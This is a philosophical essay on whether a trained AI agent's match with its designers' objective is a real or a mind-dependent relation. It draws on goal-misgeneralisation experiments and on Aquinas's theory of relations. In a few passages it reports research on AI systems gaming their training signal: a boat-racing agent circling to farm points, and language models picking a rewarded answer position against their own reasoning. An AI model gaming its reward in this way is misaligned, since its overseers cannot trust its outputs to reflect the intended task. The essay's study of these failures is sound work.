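# Whether the relation between an AI system's outputs and its designers' objectives is real or supplied by the mind

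## The question, and what is needed to state it

Engineers build most present-day AI systems by training, which means adjusting a program's internal numbers over many trials until its outputs come out the way the engineers want. People then say that the system does what its designers wanted, that it follows the designers' objective (what they want it to do), or that it has acquired a goal of its own. Each statement claims that the system or its outputs stand in some relation to something else. Philosophers since Aristotle have disputed what relations are, and whether things stand in them on their own account or only when a mind compares them. The same question arises for AI systems. When an output fits the designers' objective, the fit may belong to the output and the objective themselves, or the person who compares them may supply it.

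### The corridor and CoinRun

In an invented example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent (a program that chooses actions) starts in cell 3 and can step left or right. Its designers want it to reach a coin. During training the coin is always in cell 5, and the agent learns to go right. The designers then test it with the coin in cell 1. The agent goes right again and ends in cell 5 without reaching the coin.

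The corridor simplifies an experiment with CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right; only the coin gives a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on that layout and tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings, scores badly, and appears to optimise some reward other than the intended one. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were far better at going for the coin in the test.

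*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure, and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. But a small share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from its stand-in is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in three maze games and varied how often the two goals called for different behaviour. In two of the games, ordinary training kept producing the wrong behaviour until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals; in the third, 1% was enough. Rare cases can fail to help because they barely affect the score. In the corridor, if the coin lies in cell 1 in one training run out of a hundred, an agent that always goes right still collects 99 coins, and training that only has to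 reach nearly the best score may stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results, though not in every case, from methods that keep choosing the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score.

Brown and Young (2026) studied which stand-in an agent will pick up. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of objects, many of them new. A simple ranking of objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, and preferences from an early stage of training survived a later stage with a different target. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in one of their mazes, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose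 a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The agents' choices follow patterns, but the conflicting results suggest that we can't predict those patterns from first principles.

### What a training signal does

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with a large set of numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training used in all the experiments above, the parameters determine the probability of each action available to the agent, and the program picks an action at random according to those probabilities. After a trial, the training procedure calculates which small change to each parameter would have made the actions just taken more likely, then moves the parameters in that direction by an amount that depends on the reward. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), this raises the probability of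 actions correlated with a high return (the total reward from a trial) and lowers the probability of actions correlated with a low return. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same rule for language models, with a positive score making an action more likely in future and a negative score making it less likely. The rule does not take into account why an action earned its reward.

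Suppose the corridor agent steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^−(b + wc)), where *b* is its plain lean to the right and *w* is the weight it gives to the coin's direction *c*, which is +1 when the coin lies to the right and −1 when it lies to the left. Throughout training *c* is +1, so only the sum *b* + *w* affects what the agent does, and every update changes *b* and *w* by the same amount. An agent with *b* = 4 and *w* = 0 steps right about 98% of the time. So does an agent with *b* = 0 and *w* = 4, and it earns the same rewards. When the coin is in cell 1, *c* is −1 and the probability depends on *b* − *w*, so the first agent still steps right about 98% of the time but the second steps left about 98% of the time. More training with the coin in cell 5 would never change *b* − *w* for either agent. The agent in the example is the one with *w* = 0. According to Langosco and colleagues,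 the outcome in a real network depends on which regularities the network and the training method pick up most easily.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal itself above all else. The corridor example supports only the weaker claim that a training signal can be right in every trial and still not determine what the agent does elsewhere.

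In the corridor the training signal and the designers' objective agree, since reward comes only from the coin, but in other cases they can disagree. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score the developers took as a fair stand-in for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20% higher than human players. It did very well by its training signal, unlike the CoinRun agent, which did badly by its own in the test.

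### Match, tracking and goal

The remark that the corridor agent "did what its designers wanted" can express three different claims.

An output *matches* the objective when it satisfies the objective's content, whatever the reason. The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin. It did so in training, so all its training outputs matched, but its output in the test did not.

Outputs *track* something when they vary with it because of it, and would have been different if it had been different. What the objective calls for changes with the coin's position, so an agent whose steps depended on that position would track what the designers wanted from case to case. The corridor agent does not track this, and did not even during training, when all its outputs matched the objective. An agent can also track what the designers wanted without matching it, for example by always running away from the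 coin.

| Rule the agent follows | Coin in cell 5 | Coin in cell 1 | Does the output track the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | match | no match | no |
| Go towards the coin | match | match | yes |
| Go away from the coin | no match | no match | yes |

It matters what the outputs are supposed to track. If the designers had wanted the agent in cell 1 all along, they would have put the reward there, and the agent would presumably have learned to go left. In that sense its behaviour depends on their wishes, through its training, even though it does not depend on the coin.

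Real systems are less clean than the table. Even the CoinRun agents that had only ever met coins at the right-hand end missed the coin in the test less often than a policy blind to coins would have, according to Langosco and colleagues. That might be a trace of tracking. It might also be something duller: *CoinRun* (2023) considers a small advantage of 3.63% in its own standard agent, and finds it plausible that the agent had merely learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. (The same work reports that a different training method, which went on learning in the test levels without any reward there, did lead an agent to the coin.)

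One part of a language model's output can seem to track the right thing while another part does not. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the correct answer was always option A, much like the coin that always lies to the right. They then shuffled the options. One small model, which got about 67% of the questions right after ordinary training, got 26% right after this training and chose A 99% of the time. The same training did almost no harm to some larger models. In the affected models, the written reasoning quite often reached the correct number, but the model chose the wrong letter, following the position that had earned the reward. An automatic check found this mismatch in roughly 19% and 29% of the answers from two of these models.

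Saying that a system has a *goal* makes a further claim, that it is trying to bring something about. If an iron ball is placed in cell 3 and a strong magnet is hidden inside the coin, the ball rolls to the coin wherever the coin lies. Its final position both matches what the designers wanted and tracks the coin, yet few people would say that the ball is trying to get there. People do readily ascribe a goal to the agent that fails the test, but they then have to say which one, because "go right", "reach cell 5" and "touch the end wall" all fit what it did. Langosco and colleagues separated two candidates in CoinRun by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall".

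Further tests of that kind can keep dividing hypotheses into finer ones, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that this ever establishes a fact about the system alone. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want this cheese, or any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and they hold that how finely to describe the goal is open to negotiation. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, though *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for evidence of it in a system's internal states as well as in its behaviour. Even if they are right about goals, their conclusion does not carry over to match without more argument, because it is much easier to settle whether the agent is in the coin's cell than what it wants.

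### Relation, term and foundation

To ask whether a match needs a mind, we have to distinguish the parts of a match, and the simplest model is a comparison of two people's heights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Relations* uses Simmias and Socrates. Suppose Simmias is 180 centimetres tall and Socrates 170. The *relation*, being taller than, is whatever makes it true that Simmias is taller than Socrates. The two men are its *terms*, the things related. Their heights are its *foundation*, the feature of each term on which the relation rests. The foundation can change while the relation stays the same, as when both men grow by a centimetre. Socrates can also become the shorter man without changing, if Simmias outgrows him.

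In the corridor case, the two terms of the relation are an output, which is the agent's ending up in a certain cell, and the designers' objective. The match between them depends on where the agent ends up, where the coin is, and the content of the objective, which is that the agent should end up where the coin is.

Most medieval philosophers thought it absurd that Simmias could be taller than Socrates only if someone observed them. Peter Auriol, who died in 1322, disagreed. He argued that a relation would have to be a kind of interval between two things, and that since nothing outside the mind could bear such an interval, relations exist only in the mind's apprehension. William Ockham, a little later, agreed that relations as such are concepts in the mind, but held that things are related, just as fire is hot, whatever the intellect does. Scholastic writers already had terms for this contrast.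 They called a relation "real" if a thing has it through something in itself, and a "relation of reason" if the thing has it only in the way a mind conceives it.

### Three senses of "depends on a mind"

A relation may depend on a mind because one of its terms is a thought, because it exists only while someone compares the terms, or because someone has to choose the respect in which to compare them, such as height or weight. The match between an output and the designers' objective plainly depends on a mind in the first way, since if nobody had wanted anything of the agent, there would be nothing for its output to match. This dependence does not imply that the match is "only in the mind".

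Having a wish is separate from comparing an event with it, and the comparison may come hours later or never. Suppose the designers settle on their objective one evening, start a run with the coin in cell 5, and go to sleep. At midnight the agent enters cell 5. Nobody is comparing anything at that moment, but the designers still want the agent to reach the coin, as people go on wanting things while they sleep, and the agent has reached it. In the morning they read the log and find out that the run succeeded. If the log had shown the agent in cell 1, comparing that result with their objective could not have made the run a success.

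A follower of Auriol can answer that at midnight there was only an agent, a coin and a wish, and that the match began to exist only when the reader came along in the morning. This answer is consistent, but it cannot depend on the objective being a thought, because Auriol would have to say the same about the relation between Simmias and Socrates, neither of whom is a thought. It depends instead on his general view of relations, which needs its own defence.

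Choosing the respect in which to compare the two terms is a separate matter. Someone reading the log can ask whether the agent reached the coin, or whether it got there in the minimum of two steps. Choosing the question does not settle the answer, just as deciding to compare two men by height does not settle which of them is taller. One can also compare two stones by weight or by colour, so this freedom does not arise because one of the terms is a thought. If anything, a thought with a definite content narrows the choice. Given that the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, its final cell is relevant to whether they got what they wanted, but its speed is not.

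Difficulties arise when the objective does not cover a case. Suppose the designers never considered a corridor with two coins, and the agent picks up one and leaves the other. There may be no answer to whether they wanted this until somebody adds to the objective, and then a mind does supply something that was missing. The same problem arises with height when Simmias is wearing thick sandals and nobody has said whether to count them.

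## Aquinas's test for a real relation

Classical Greek had no noun for "relation", according to a scholar cited in *Scientia est assimilatio scientis ad rem scitam* (Limardo, 2022). Aristotle wrote instead of things "toward something". In chapter 7 of his *Categories*, he first defined relatives as whatever we describe by reference to something else, as a double is called the double of something. This definition is too broad, because a hand is always described as somebody's hand, yet it is a part of a body and not a relation. Aristotle therefore preferred to define relatives as things whose very being is to be toward another in a certain way. An output is like a hand in that it is always the output of some system, but it is itself an event or a state, which can stand in relations to other things.

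Aristotle thought of a relation as a feature that belongs to one thing and points toward another, whereas we speak of one relation between two things. If Simmias is taller than Socrates, Aristotle would count two relations, Simmias's being taller and Socrates's being shorter. *'Real Relations'* (2023), a short guide to the medieval terms, makes the same point about scholastic usage. Since each relation belongs to one man, we can ask separately whether each is real, and the answers may differ.

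### Why thinking of Socrates needs nothing in Socrates

In the *Metaphysics* (book V, chapter 15), Aristotle sorted relatives into three kinds. Some rest on number, as 4 is double 2 and 2 is half of 4. Others rest on acting and being acted on, as a thing that can heat is relative to a thing that can become hot. The third kind rests on a measure, or standard. If Simmias believes that a stone is heavy, whether he is right depends on the stone, so the stone is the measure and his belief is what it measures. Aristotle's own examples are knowledge and what we can know, and perception and what we can perceive.

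Relatives of measure are one-sided. Aristotle says an object of thought counts as related only because something else is related to it. For Simmias to be thinking about Socrates, Simmias has to be in a certain state of mind, but Socrates can be asleep in another city. When Simmias starts thinking about dinner instead, Socrates stops being the object of his thought, but this doesn't change anything in Socrates.

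Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, explained the difference by where an action ends. A fire's action on a pot of water ends in the water, which gets hotter, whereas an act of thought does not pass into the thing outside the mind and change it. He made this argument in *The Simplicity of the Divine Essence*, Question 7 of his *Disputed Questions on the Power of God* (*De potentia*). He noticed that perception looks like a counterexample, because a visible thing does act on the eye. He answered that the thing has a real relation to the eye it alters, but that this alteration is not yet the act of seeing, in which the thing has no part.

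Medieval philosophers held that relations always come in pairs, at least in our conception of them. For example, we find it hard to think of Simmias as thinking about Socrates without also thinking of Socrates as thought about. When only one member of a pair corresponds to anything outside the mind, the mind supplies the other, called a relation of reason, and treats it as a feature of the thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the notion of a relation of reason does not appear explicitly in Aristotle. Latin writers took it up in the thirteenth century, possibly from the Persian philosopher Avicenna.

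### Aquinas's three groups

Aquinas held that God became creator of the world without changing, so he used the distinction to place the new feature wholly in the world. In the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 13, article 7), he fitted this case into a general division of related pairs. Either both relations are real, or both are relations of reason, or one is real and its converse is a relation of reason. Pairs of the last kind are called mixed relations.

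| Pair | Relation of the first to the second | Relation of the second to the first |
|---|---|---|
| A thing and itself | of reason | of reason |
| Something that exists and something that does not | of reason | of reason |
| Double and half | real | real |
| Father and son | real | real |
| Knowledge and the thing known | real | of reason |
| A man and the column to his right | real | of reason |

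The relation of a thing to itself is supplied by the mind, which takes one thing twice and treats it as two. The mind also supplies the relation when one of the terms does not exist, because it has to treat that term as though it did. The relation between double and half is real on both sides because each thing has its own quantity. The relation between father and son is also real on both sides, because one acted and the other came to be through that action. Aquinas says that a mixed relation, which is real on only one side, arises when the two terms "do not belong to a single order". For example, knowledge is by its nature directed at something, but a stone considered in itself is just a stone, even though it can be known.

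The column example is adapted from Boethius, who imagined a man walking up beside another man; later writers replaced the second man with a column. In *The Simplicity of the Divine Essence*, Aquinas says that a man has a right and a left because he has the power to move himself, which a column lacks. If the column stands to a woman's right and she turns round, it is then on her left. The foundation of the relation is her own right side, and the column has no right side of its own.

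The same two things can also have a real relation in one respect and a relation of reason in another. Muller (1995), in *Real Relations and the Divine*, imagines a table that is the same on all sides. Whether he is in front of or behind it is a matter of perspective, because the table has no front. But he and the table are equally present in the room, and this relation is real on both sides because each has a bodily location. Muller adds that modern physics undermines the version of the example in which a man walks round the table and only he changes, since gravitational and electromagnetic forces slightly change the table too. This objection works only against an argument that relies on the table not changing, and the argument about perspective relies only on the table having no front.

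A thing can acquire a real relation without changing, as Socrates does when Simmias outgrows him. Limardo reports that Aquinas explains this by saying that such a relation was already in the unchanged man "as in its root", because he had the height on which it rests, whereas the column never had anything comparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Medieval Theories of Relations*, Albert the Great, who taught Aquinas, at first classed every relation that a thing gains without changing as a relation of reason, but later abandoned the idea.

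### The conditions

Aquinas never listed his requirements for a real relation in one place, so scholars have assembled them from scattered passages. According to Muller, the thing that has the relation (its subject), the thing it is related to (its term), and the foundation must all be real. Svoboda (2016), in *John Poinsot on Categorial Relations*, adds that the subject and the term must be distinct, and calls these four conditions necessary and sufficient. In a note, however, he also requires the foundations on the two sides to be of the same type, as when two apples are alike because both are red.

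Aquinas insists that knowledge is really related to the thing known, which would be impossible if every real relation needed a ground of the same order in both things. In *The Simplicity of the Divine Essence* he requires this only for a *mutual* real relation. The condition therefore makes better sense as a test of the converse relation, from the second thing to the first. On this reading, one thing's relation to another is real if both exist, they are distinct, and something in the first grounds the relation. The converse is also real if the second thing has a ground of the same order.

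*'Real Relations'* has a stricter condition, that the foundation must *require* the relation. God's power and will do not require that creatures exist, so on this view God has no real relation to them. Many ordinary cases of making also fail this condition, since a builder's skill, for example, doesn't require any particular house. Aquinas says that a builder's existence does not depend on the house. But he also says that natural agents act by an action that reaches the thing acted on, and that causes which get some good from their effects are ordered to those effects. A human builder works on the bricks and profits from the house, so he seems to have a real relation to it, and the stricter condition therefore suits the case of God better than that of builders.

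Scholars also disagree about how many kinds of foundation Aquinas recognizes. In *The Simplicity of the Divine Essence* he gives two, saying that one thing is ordered to another only by quantity or by active and passive power. In his commentary on the *Metaphysics* he follows Aristotle and gives three, including measure. Svoboda reports that R. W. Schmidt attributes the first view to Aquinas and Mark Henninger the second. They also disagree about whether a relation is distinct from its foundation. Svoboda argues in *Aquinas on Real Relation* (2016) that for Aquinas the two are really distinct.

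### Does self-identity depend on minds?

If self-identity is a relation of reason, and relations of reason depend on a mind's activity, then it seems, absurdly, that a rock would not be identical with itself unless someone thought about it. Aquinas considers a parallel objection about God in article 11 of *The Simplicity of the Divine Essence*. According to the objection, there would be no relations of reason without created minds, but God would still be Lord and Creator, so being Lord cannot be a relation of reason.

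Aquinas replies that a man is really identical with himself, even though the relation is one of reason, because the *cause* of the relation is real. That cause is the unity of the man's substance, meaning that he is one thing. The intellect considers this unity as a relation, as though the man were two things that turned out to be the same. In the same way, God really has the power to compel subjects, and would have it even if no created mind existed.

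This answers the absurdity. Without any minds, the rock would still be one thing, and its identity with itself requires nothing more. The mind adds a way of representing this fact, and Aquinas says it makes no mistake in doing so, because it does not judge that the rock really has an order to itself.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, this reply means that things can be related even if their relations do not exist, so we have to give up the natural thought that things are related *by* their relations. Medieval writers accepted similar results elsewhere. They said that Homer would be blind even if his blindness did not exist, because he need only lack sight to be blind. Henry Harclay, writing a generation or two after Aquinas, avoided the problem for self-identity by arguing that it is not a relation, since a relation needs two distinct terms.

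The reply works only where something outside the mind is sufficient for the fact. Aquinas distinguishes relations that follow from our way of understanding things, such as self-identity, from those that the mind devises and applies to things *as it understands them*, such as the relation of a species to its genus. A world without minds could contain horses, each of them one thing, but nothing in that world would sort a concept of horse under a concept of animal. So classifying something as a relation of reason does not settle whether the corresponding fact depends on a mind, and we still have to look for the fact's cause.

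Aquinas's reasoning about self-identity might also make relations he considers real unnecessary. If a rock's unity is enough to make it identical with itself, without a real relation of self-identity, then the heights of Simmias and Socrates might be enough to make one man taller, without a real relation of being taller. Ockham later extended this reasoning to relations in general. Aquinas can answer that a real relation requires at least two things, and that two men with two heights meet this requirement. But this shows only that a real relation between them is possible, not that we need one.

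### The corridor agent and the designers' wish

"The designers' objective" can mean their desire, which is a thought, or what they desire, which is a state of affairs. Whether the outputs' relation to the objective meets Aquinas's conditions for a real relation depends on which is meant.

The test can be applied first to the thought, in the training run where the agent enters cell 5 at midnight while the coin is there and the designers are asleep. The subject of the relation is the agent's position, which corresponds to a physical state of the computer running the program. If that correspondence is allowed to count, the subject exists. A strict follower of Aquinas might not allow it, because Aquinas's subjects are things like men and stones, and a place in a simulated corridor is not obviously a feature of any such thing.

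The term of the relation is the designers' wish that the agent reach the coin. The wish exists in a mind, but it is a state of a person, like Simmias's thought of Socrates, and Aquinas counts such states as real rather than as relations of reason. This holds even while the designers are asleep. On Svoboda's account, Aquinas's view of how thoughts relate to their objects covers lasting habits and powers of the mind as well as acts of knowing, and a wish that persists through sleep is more like a habit than an act. The wish is also distinct from the position.

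A foundation is harder to find. Suppose a farmer hopes for rain on Tuesday and it rains that day. The rain fulfils his hope, but nothing in the rain is directed at him or his hope, and it would have fallen anyway. Its being hoped for is therefore a relation of reason, like Socrates's being thought about by Simmias. Unlike the rain, the corridor agent's behaviour depends, through its training, on what the designers wanted. Aquinas holds that an effect always has a real order to its cause, so the behaviour has a real relation to the designers' wish, founded on acting and being acted on.

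That relation is different from the match, because in the test the same agent's behaviour depends on the designers' wish just as much as before, yet the output does not match. If the match is a real relation in the agent, it must rest on something that differs between the two runs, and the obvious candidate is the agent's position relative to the coin.

The answer depends on whether Aquinas recognised two kinds of foundation for a real relation or three. If he recognised only quantity and causal dependence, the agent's position cannot ground a real relation to the wish, because position grounds a quantitative relation only to something else that has a position, such as the coin. That leaves causal dependence, which is the same in both runs. If he also recognised measure, a thing can be really related to a standard of a different sort from itself, as a belief about a stone is related to the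 stone. The agent's position can then be related to the wish as a thing measured is to its measure, provided that a maker's idea can be the measure of what he makes, as Aquinas thought.

The converse relation, the wish's being fulfilled by the agent's position, fails the condition about order. A wish has no place in the corridor, and this one did not come from the agent's steps, so it has nothing of the same kind as the agent's position on which a real relation could rest. If measure counts as a foundation, then, the match is a mixed relation, real in the agent and of reason in the wish. (The designers as trainers are another matter. They acted on the program and stood to gain from it, so by Aquinas's remarks about natural causes they probably do have a real relation to the agent they made.)

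This verdict holds only while the designers' wish exists. Suppose they abandon the project at eleven o'clock and no longer want anything from the agent, but forget to turn the program off. At midnight the agent still enters cell 5, but the wish that was the relation's term is gone, so there is no real relation to it. Aquinas says that when a relation's term disappears, the relation ceases in act but remains in its cause, as a source of heat remains when we take away the thing it was heating.

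### The objective as a state not yet realised

Now suppose the objective is the state of affairs the designers want, namely that the agent is where the coin is. At the start of the run, the agent is in cell 3 and that state does not exist. In *The Simplicity of the Divine Essence*, Aquinas says that when the mind compares a present thing with a future one and calls the first earlier, the relation is one of reason, because the future thing does not exist. The same applies to the agent in cell 3 and its future arrival at the coin, even though the agent may have everything it needs to get there. Aquinas does count a heavy body's inclination toward the centre as a real relation, but the centre, unlike the agent's arrival, already exists when the movement begins.

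When the agent reaches the coin, the wanted state exists, but the outcome and the objective are not distinct terms, because the run ends in the same state the designers wanted. Saying that the outcome matches the objective names that state twice, as when we say that a man is identical with himself. In the test, the agent does not reach the coin, so the wanted state never exists and the outcome has nothing to be related to. A real relation requires terms that are distinct and that both exist. Neither run meets both conditions, so in each case the relation is one of reason on both sides.

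One could try to keep the terms distinct in the successful run in two ways. The first is to treat the objective as a general type of state and the outcome as an instance of it. But that relation looks much like the relation of a thing to its species, which Aquinas counts as a relation of reason. The second is to say that the output is only the agent's being in cell 5, which is part of a larger state that also includes the coin's being there. Aquinas does list part and whole among real relations, but he is speaking of quantities, and it is not clear that states of affairs have parts in his sense. Even if they do, this solution applies only to the successful run.

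Aquinas's reply about self-identity helps here because a relation of reason may still have a real cause. At midnight the agent and the coin are in the same cell, and given what the designers want, that is enough for the run to have succeeded. The failure in the test resembles Homer's blindness because it requires only that the wanted state be absent, which it is if the agent and the coin are in different cells. The designers' wish is no longer one of the terms, but it still has a part in both cases because it alone makes one of the corridor's many possible states the objective.

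The reply is less helpful for the agent in cell 3. We may want to say that the agent is already on its way to its objective, but only its parameters, its position and the coin exist at that moment. With the coin in cell 5, the agent will very probably arrive, but there is not yet an arrival for its present steps to be related to.

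## The maker's idea as the measure of the thing made

The corridor agent's final position can have a real relation to the designers' wish only if a maker's idea can be the measure of what he makes. Aquinas argued that it can while discussing truth, which he defined as a conformity between a thing and an intellect. We mostly call beliefs and statements true, but we also talk of true gold or a true friend. The definition covers both uses because it leaves open which of the two, thing or intellect, has to conform to the other.

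### Which side has to conform

In question 1, article 2 of his *Disputed Questions on Truth* (*De veritate*), Aquinas settles this by asking which side causes the other. To find out how things are, we use what he calls the speculative intellect, which gets its knowledge from things. Things are then the measure, as the stone was of Simmias's belief about it. To make something, we use the practical intellect, which causes things. If a builder plans three rooms and his workmen build four, the house is wrong, so the plan is the measure of the house. The same person uses both intellects, since a builder who wants to know how many rooms his workmen built has to count them like anyone else.

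On this view God's intellect measures everything, and nothing measures it. A stone conforms to God's idea of it and in turn measures what people believe about it. Human minds measure only artifacts. In *Lecture 2* of his commentary on book X of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, Aquinas gives the general rule that knowledge which causes a thing must also be its measure. He adds that an artifact is complete to the extent that it attains a likeness to the maker's art.

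Designers both want their objective and have it in mind. Aquinas separates the two, saying that "good" expresses a thing's relation to desire and "true" its relation to intellect. Fulfilling the objective can concern truth as well as goodness, because designers who want the agent to reach the coin must also conceive of its reaching the coin. What they conceive can be the measure, even if they would never have built anything without the desire.

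### The maker's mind and other minds

A house can fit the ideas of its builder, its buyer and a stranger who walks past. In his question on truth (*Summa Theologiae* I, q. 16, a. 1), Aquinas distinguishes two ways a thing can relate to an intellect. The relation is *per se* (through the thing itself) if the thing depends on that intellect for its existence, and *per accidens* (incidental) if the intellect can only know the thing. The house has a per se relation to the builder's mind and a per accidens relation to the stranger's. Aquinas thinks we should judge a thing by what belongs to it per se, so a house is a true house, without qualification, when it resembles the form in the builder's mind.

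Aquinas treats falsity the same way in the next question. In the 1947 English edition of *The Summa Theologica*, an artifact is false "simply" when it falls short of the form of the art. A thing can be false in relation to other minds only in a qualified sense, for instance because it tends to give people false beliefs, as gall does by looking like honey. The corridor agent is false in both ways. In the test it falls short of what its makers had in mind, and in training it already tended to make onlookers believe it was heading for the coin.

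Suppose that a year after the successful midnight run, a reviewer reads the log, hoping to find agents that finish in odd-numbered cells. The agent finished in cell 5, so its output fits her wish as exactly as it fits the designers'. But she had no part in making the agent, which would have been the same if she had never lived. If Aquinas is right, conformity to the designers' wish belongs to the output as their product, so the output would be defective if it failed them, but not if it merely disappointed the reviewer.

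But we can't detect this conformity by examining the agent alone. Two teams could run the same training program with the same random numbers and reward, always with a coin in cell 5. One team wants the agent to reach the coin, and the other wants it to reach the far end of the corridor. They get identical agents. When the coin moves to cell 1, both agents still go to cell 5, so only the second team gets what it wanted. The difference lies entirely in what the teams had in mind when they made their agents.

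Scholars of Aquinas have argued about whether he would accept this. In article 4 of *Question One*, he compares the truth of things to the healthiness of food. We call food healthy because of the health of the animal that eats it, but also because of a quality in the food. Lawrence Dewan concluded that Aquinas held there that truth is a form inherent in things apart from any relation to a mind, and that Aquinas had abandoned this view by the time of the *Summa*. Ramirez (2020), in *Is Truth a Form Inherent in Things*, replies that nothing is food except in relation to some animal. An orange is healthy both because of its vitamin C and because of what vitamin C does for the person who eats it, so Aquinas is describing two contributions to one relation. Ramirez's reading also fits the other passages he cites, where Aquinas says that truth in things always involves an order to an intellect.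 The two teams' agents illustrate this reading, since each agent contributes its position, but that position can count as success only in relation to a maker's idea.

### Removing every mind

Aquinas argues that stones would still be true in relation to God's intellect if there were no human minds. If every intellect disappeared and things still existed, which he considers impossible, "the essentials of truth would in no way remain". The stones would still be hard and grey, but they would not be true in this sense because there would be no idea for them to conform to.

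This requires a mind, but the mind need not compare anything. Aquinas considers an objection from Augustine that if the true were whatever is as it appears to someone, rocks hidden deep in the earth would not be true rocks. He replies that a rock's truth depends on the intellect it came from, not on any human being seeing it.

In Aquinas's view, God always actually knows whatever he makes, but a human builder can fall asleep or move to another town. Since Aquinas bases the per se relation on the thing's dependence on a mind rather than on that mind's attention, the house should continue to conform to the builder's plan when he isn't thinking about it. By the same reasoning, the agent that reaches the coin should conform to its designers' objective even while they sleep.

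The builder's death is a harder case. According to Aquinas, God's intellect keeps natural things in existence, so they cannot outlast it, but a house can outlast its builder and everyone who remembers the plan. The house then has no real relation to the builder's idea, just as the agent had none to the wish its designers had abandoned. A follower of Aquinas can say that the workmen made the house as the builder wanted, and that this remains a fact about the past. We can say the same of a trained system whose designers have died or changed their minds.

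### Units and standards

Aquinas took the notion of a measure from Aristotle, who seems to have contradicted himself about it. *Appendix to Ig2a* sets out the conflicting passages. In book V of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle treats knowledge as a measure and says that the measure is related to the thing measured, but the thing measured is not related in its own right to the measure. In book X he says that things measure our knowledge more than our knowledge measures them, which makes knowledge the thing measured. If knowledge still depends on its object and not the other way round, then the thing measured must be related in its own right to its measure, contrary to book V.

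Each claim suits a different kind of measure. A cubit is a *unit*, and a plank keeps its length whether we measure it in cubits or in spans, so it has no special tie to the cubit. A straightedge is a *standard*. Whether the plank lies flat against it tells us something about the plank, and if it doesn't lie flat, we would have to correct the plank. The *Appendix* suggests that Aristotle may have had units in mind in book V. In both places he wanted to resist Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things and so made how things are depend on how they seem to us.

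Aquinas read both passages as though they concerned standards. This reading made Aristotle consistent and suited the doctrine that God creates things according to ideas, but the *Appendix* points out that book V plainly states the opposite. So the principle that a product is related in its own right to its maker's idea has Aristotle's support only in book X. The principle may still be correct, but Aquinas needs an argument for it beyond an appeal to authority.

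A straightedge is a standard for every plank, whoever made it, and the reviewer who wants agents in odd-numbered cells has a standard too. To show that the designers' standard is special, Aquinas has to rely on their having caused the agent, but his argument doesn't explain why causing something should give a person's standard any authority over it. The best answer is that the designers' idea helps explain why the agent exists and behaves as it does, while the reviewer's idea does not. This is a good reason to call the designers' standard the agent's *own*, but not to think that the standard is good or that anyone else ought to adopt it.

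Aristotle also required a measure to be of the same kind as what it measures, as when we measure lengths by a length. This seems to prevent an idea from measuring a house, or a wish from measuring an agent's place in a corridor. Aquinas could answer that the house in the builder's mind and the house on the ground share a form, and that the plan measures the building with respect to that form. Similarly, the designers' wish is a state of mind, but its content specifies a place in the corridor, and the agent is either in that place or not.

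John of St. Thomas (John Poinsot), a seventeenth-century follower of Aquinas, classified measures by their location. An extrinsic measure is outside the thing, like a measuring stick held against cloth, and the cloth has a real relation to it. An intrinsic measure is in the thing itself and involves no real relation, because the thing needs nothing else to be measured. Aquinas had already called the truth in things an intrinsic measure and compared it to the dimensions of a body. The designers' wish is outside the agent, so it must be an extrinsic measure. This fits the claim that the agent's match with that wish is a real relation on the agent's side, but it also means that the match depends on something outside the agent.

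John thought that some extrinsic measures need a contribution from the mind. The earlier and later parts of a motion never exist together, for example, so someone must count them as one series to measure the motion by time. This matters for objectives that concern many runs. If the designers want the agent to reach the coin in 95 runs out of 100, each run succeeds or fails on its own, but the runs do not exist at the same time. On John's view, a mind would have to add up the successes, unless a log that preserves every result is enough.

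### Whether training counts as making

Aquinas's makers are builders and painters, and it isn't obvious that people who train a neural network resemble them. In article 1 of *Question Three*, also from the *Disputed Questions on Truth*, he says that a thing is made according to an idea only if it imitates the idea because someone intended it to. A painter may accidentally produce a likeness of a man he has never thought about, but he has not made the picture according to the man's form. Likewise, if a program with random parameters reaches the coin's cell, its output matches what the designers want only by luck.

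Training begins with random parameters and random actions, but its results are not all luck, because the designers attached the reward to the coin and the reward raised the probability of the steps that led there. In Aquinas's example, an arrow flies towards a definite end without having any idea of it, because the archer has chosen the end. The training procedure has no idea of the coin either, and we can treat it as an instrument that carries out the designers' general idea. It can do this even though it uses chance, just as a potter can carry out an idea with a glaze that runs unpredictably.

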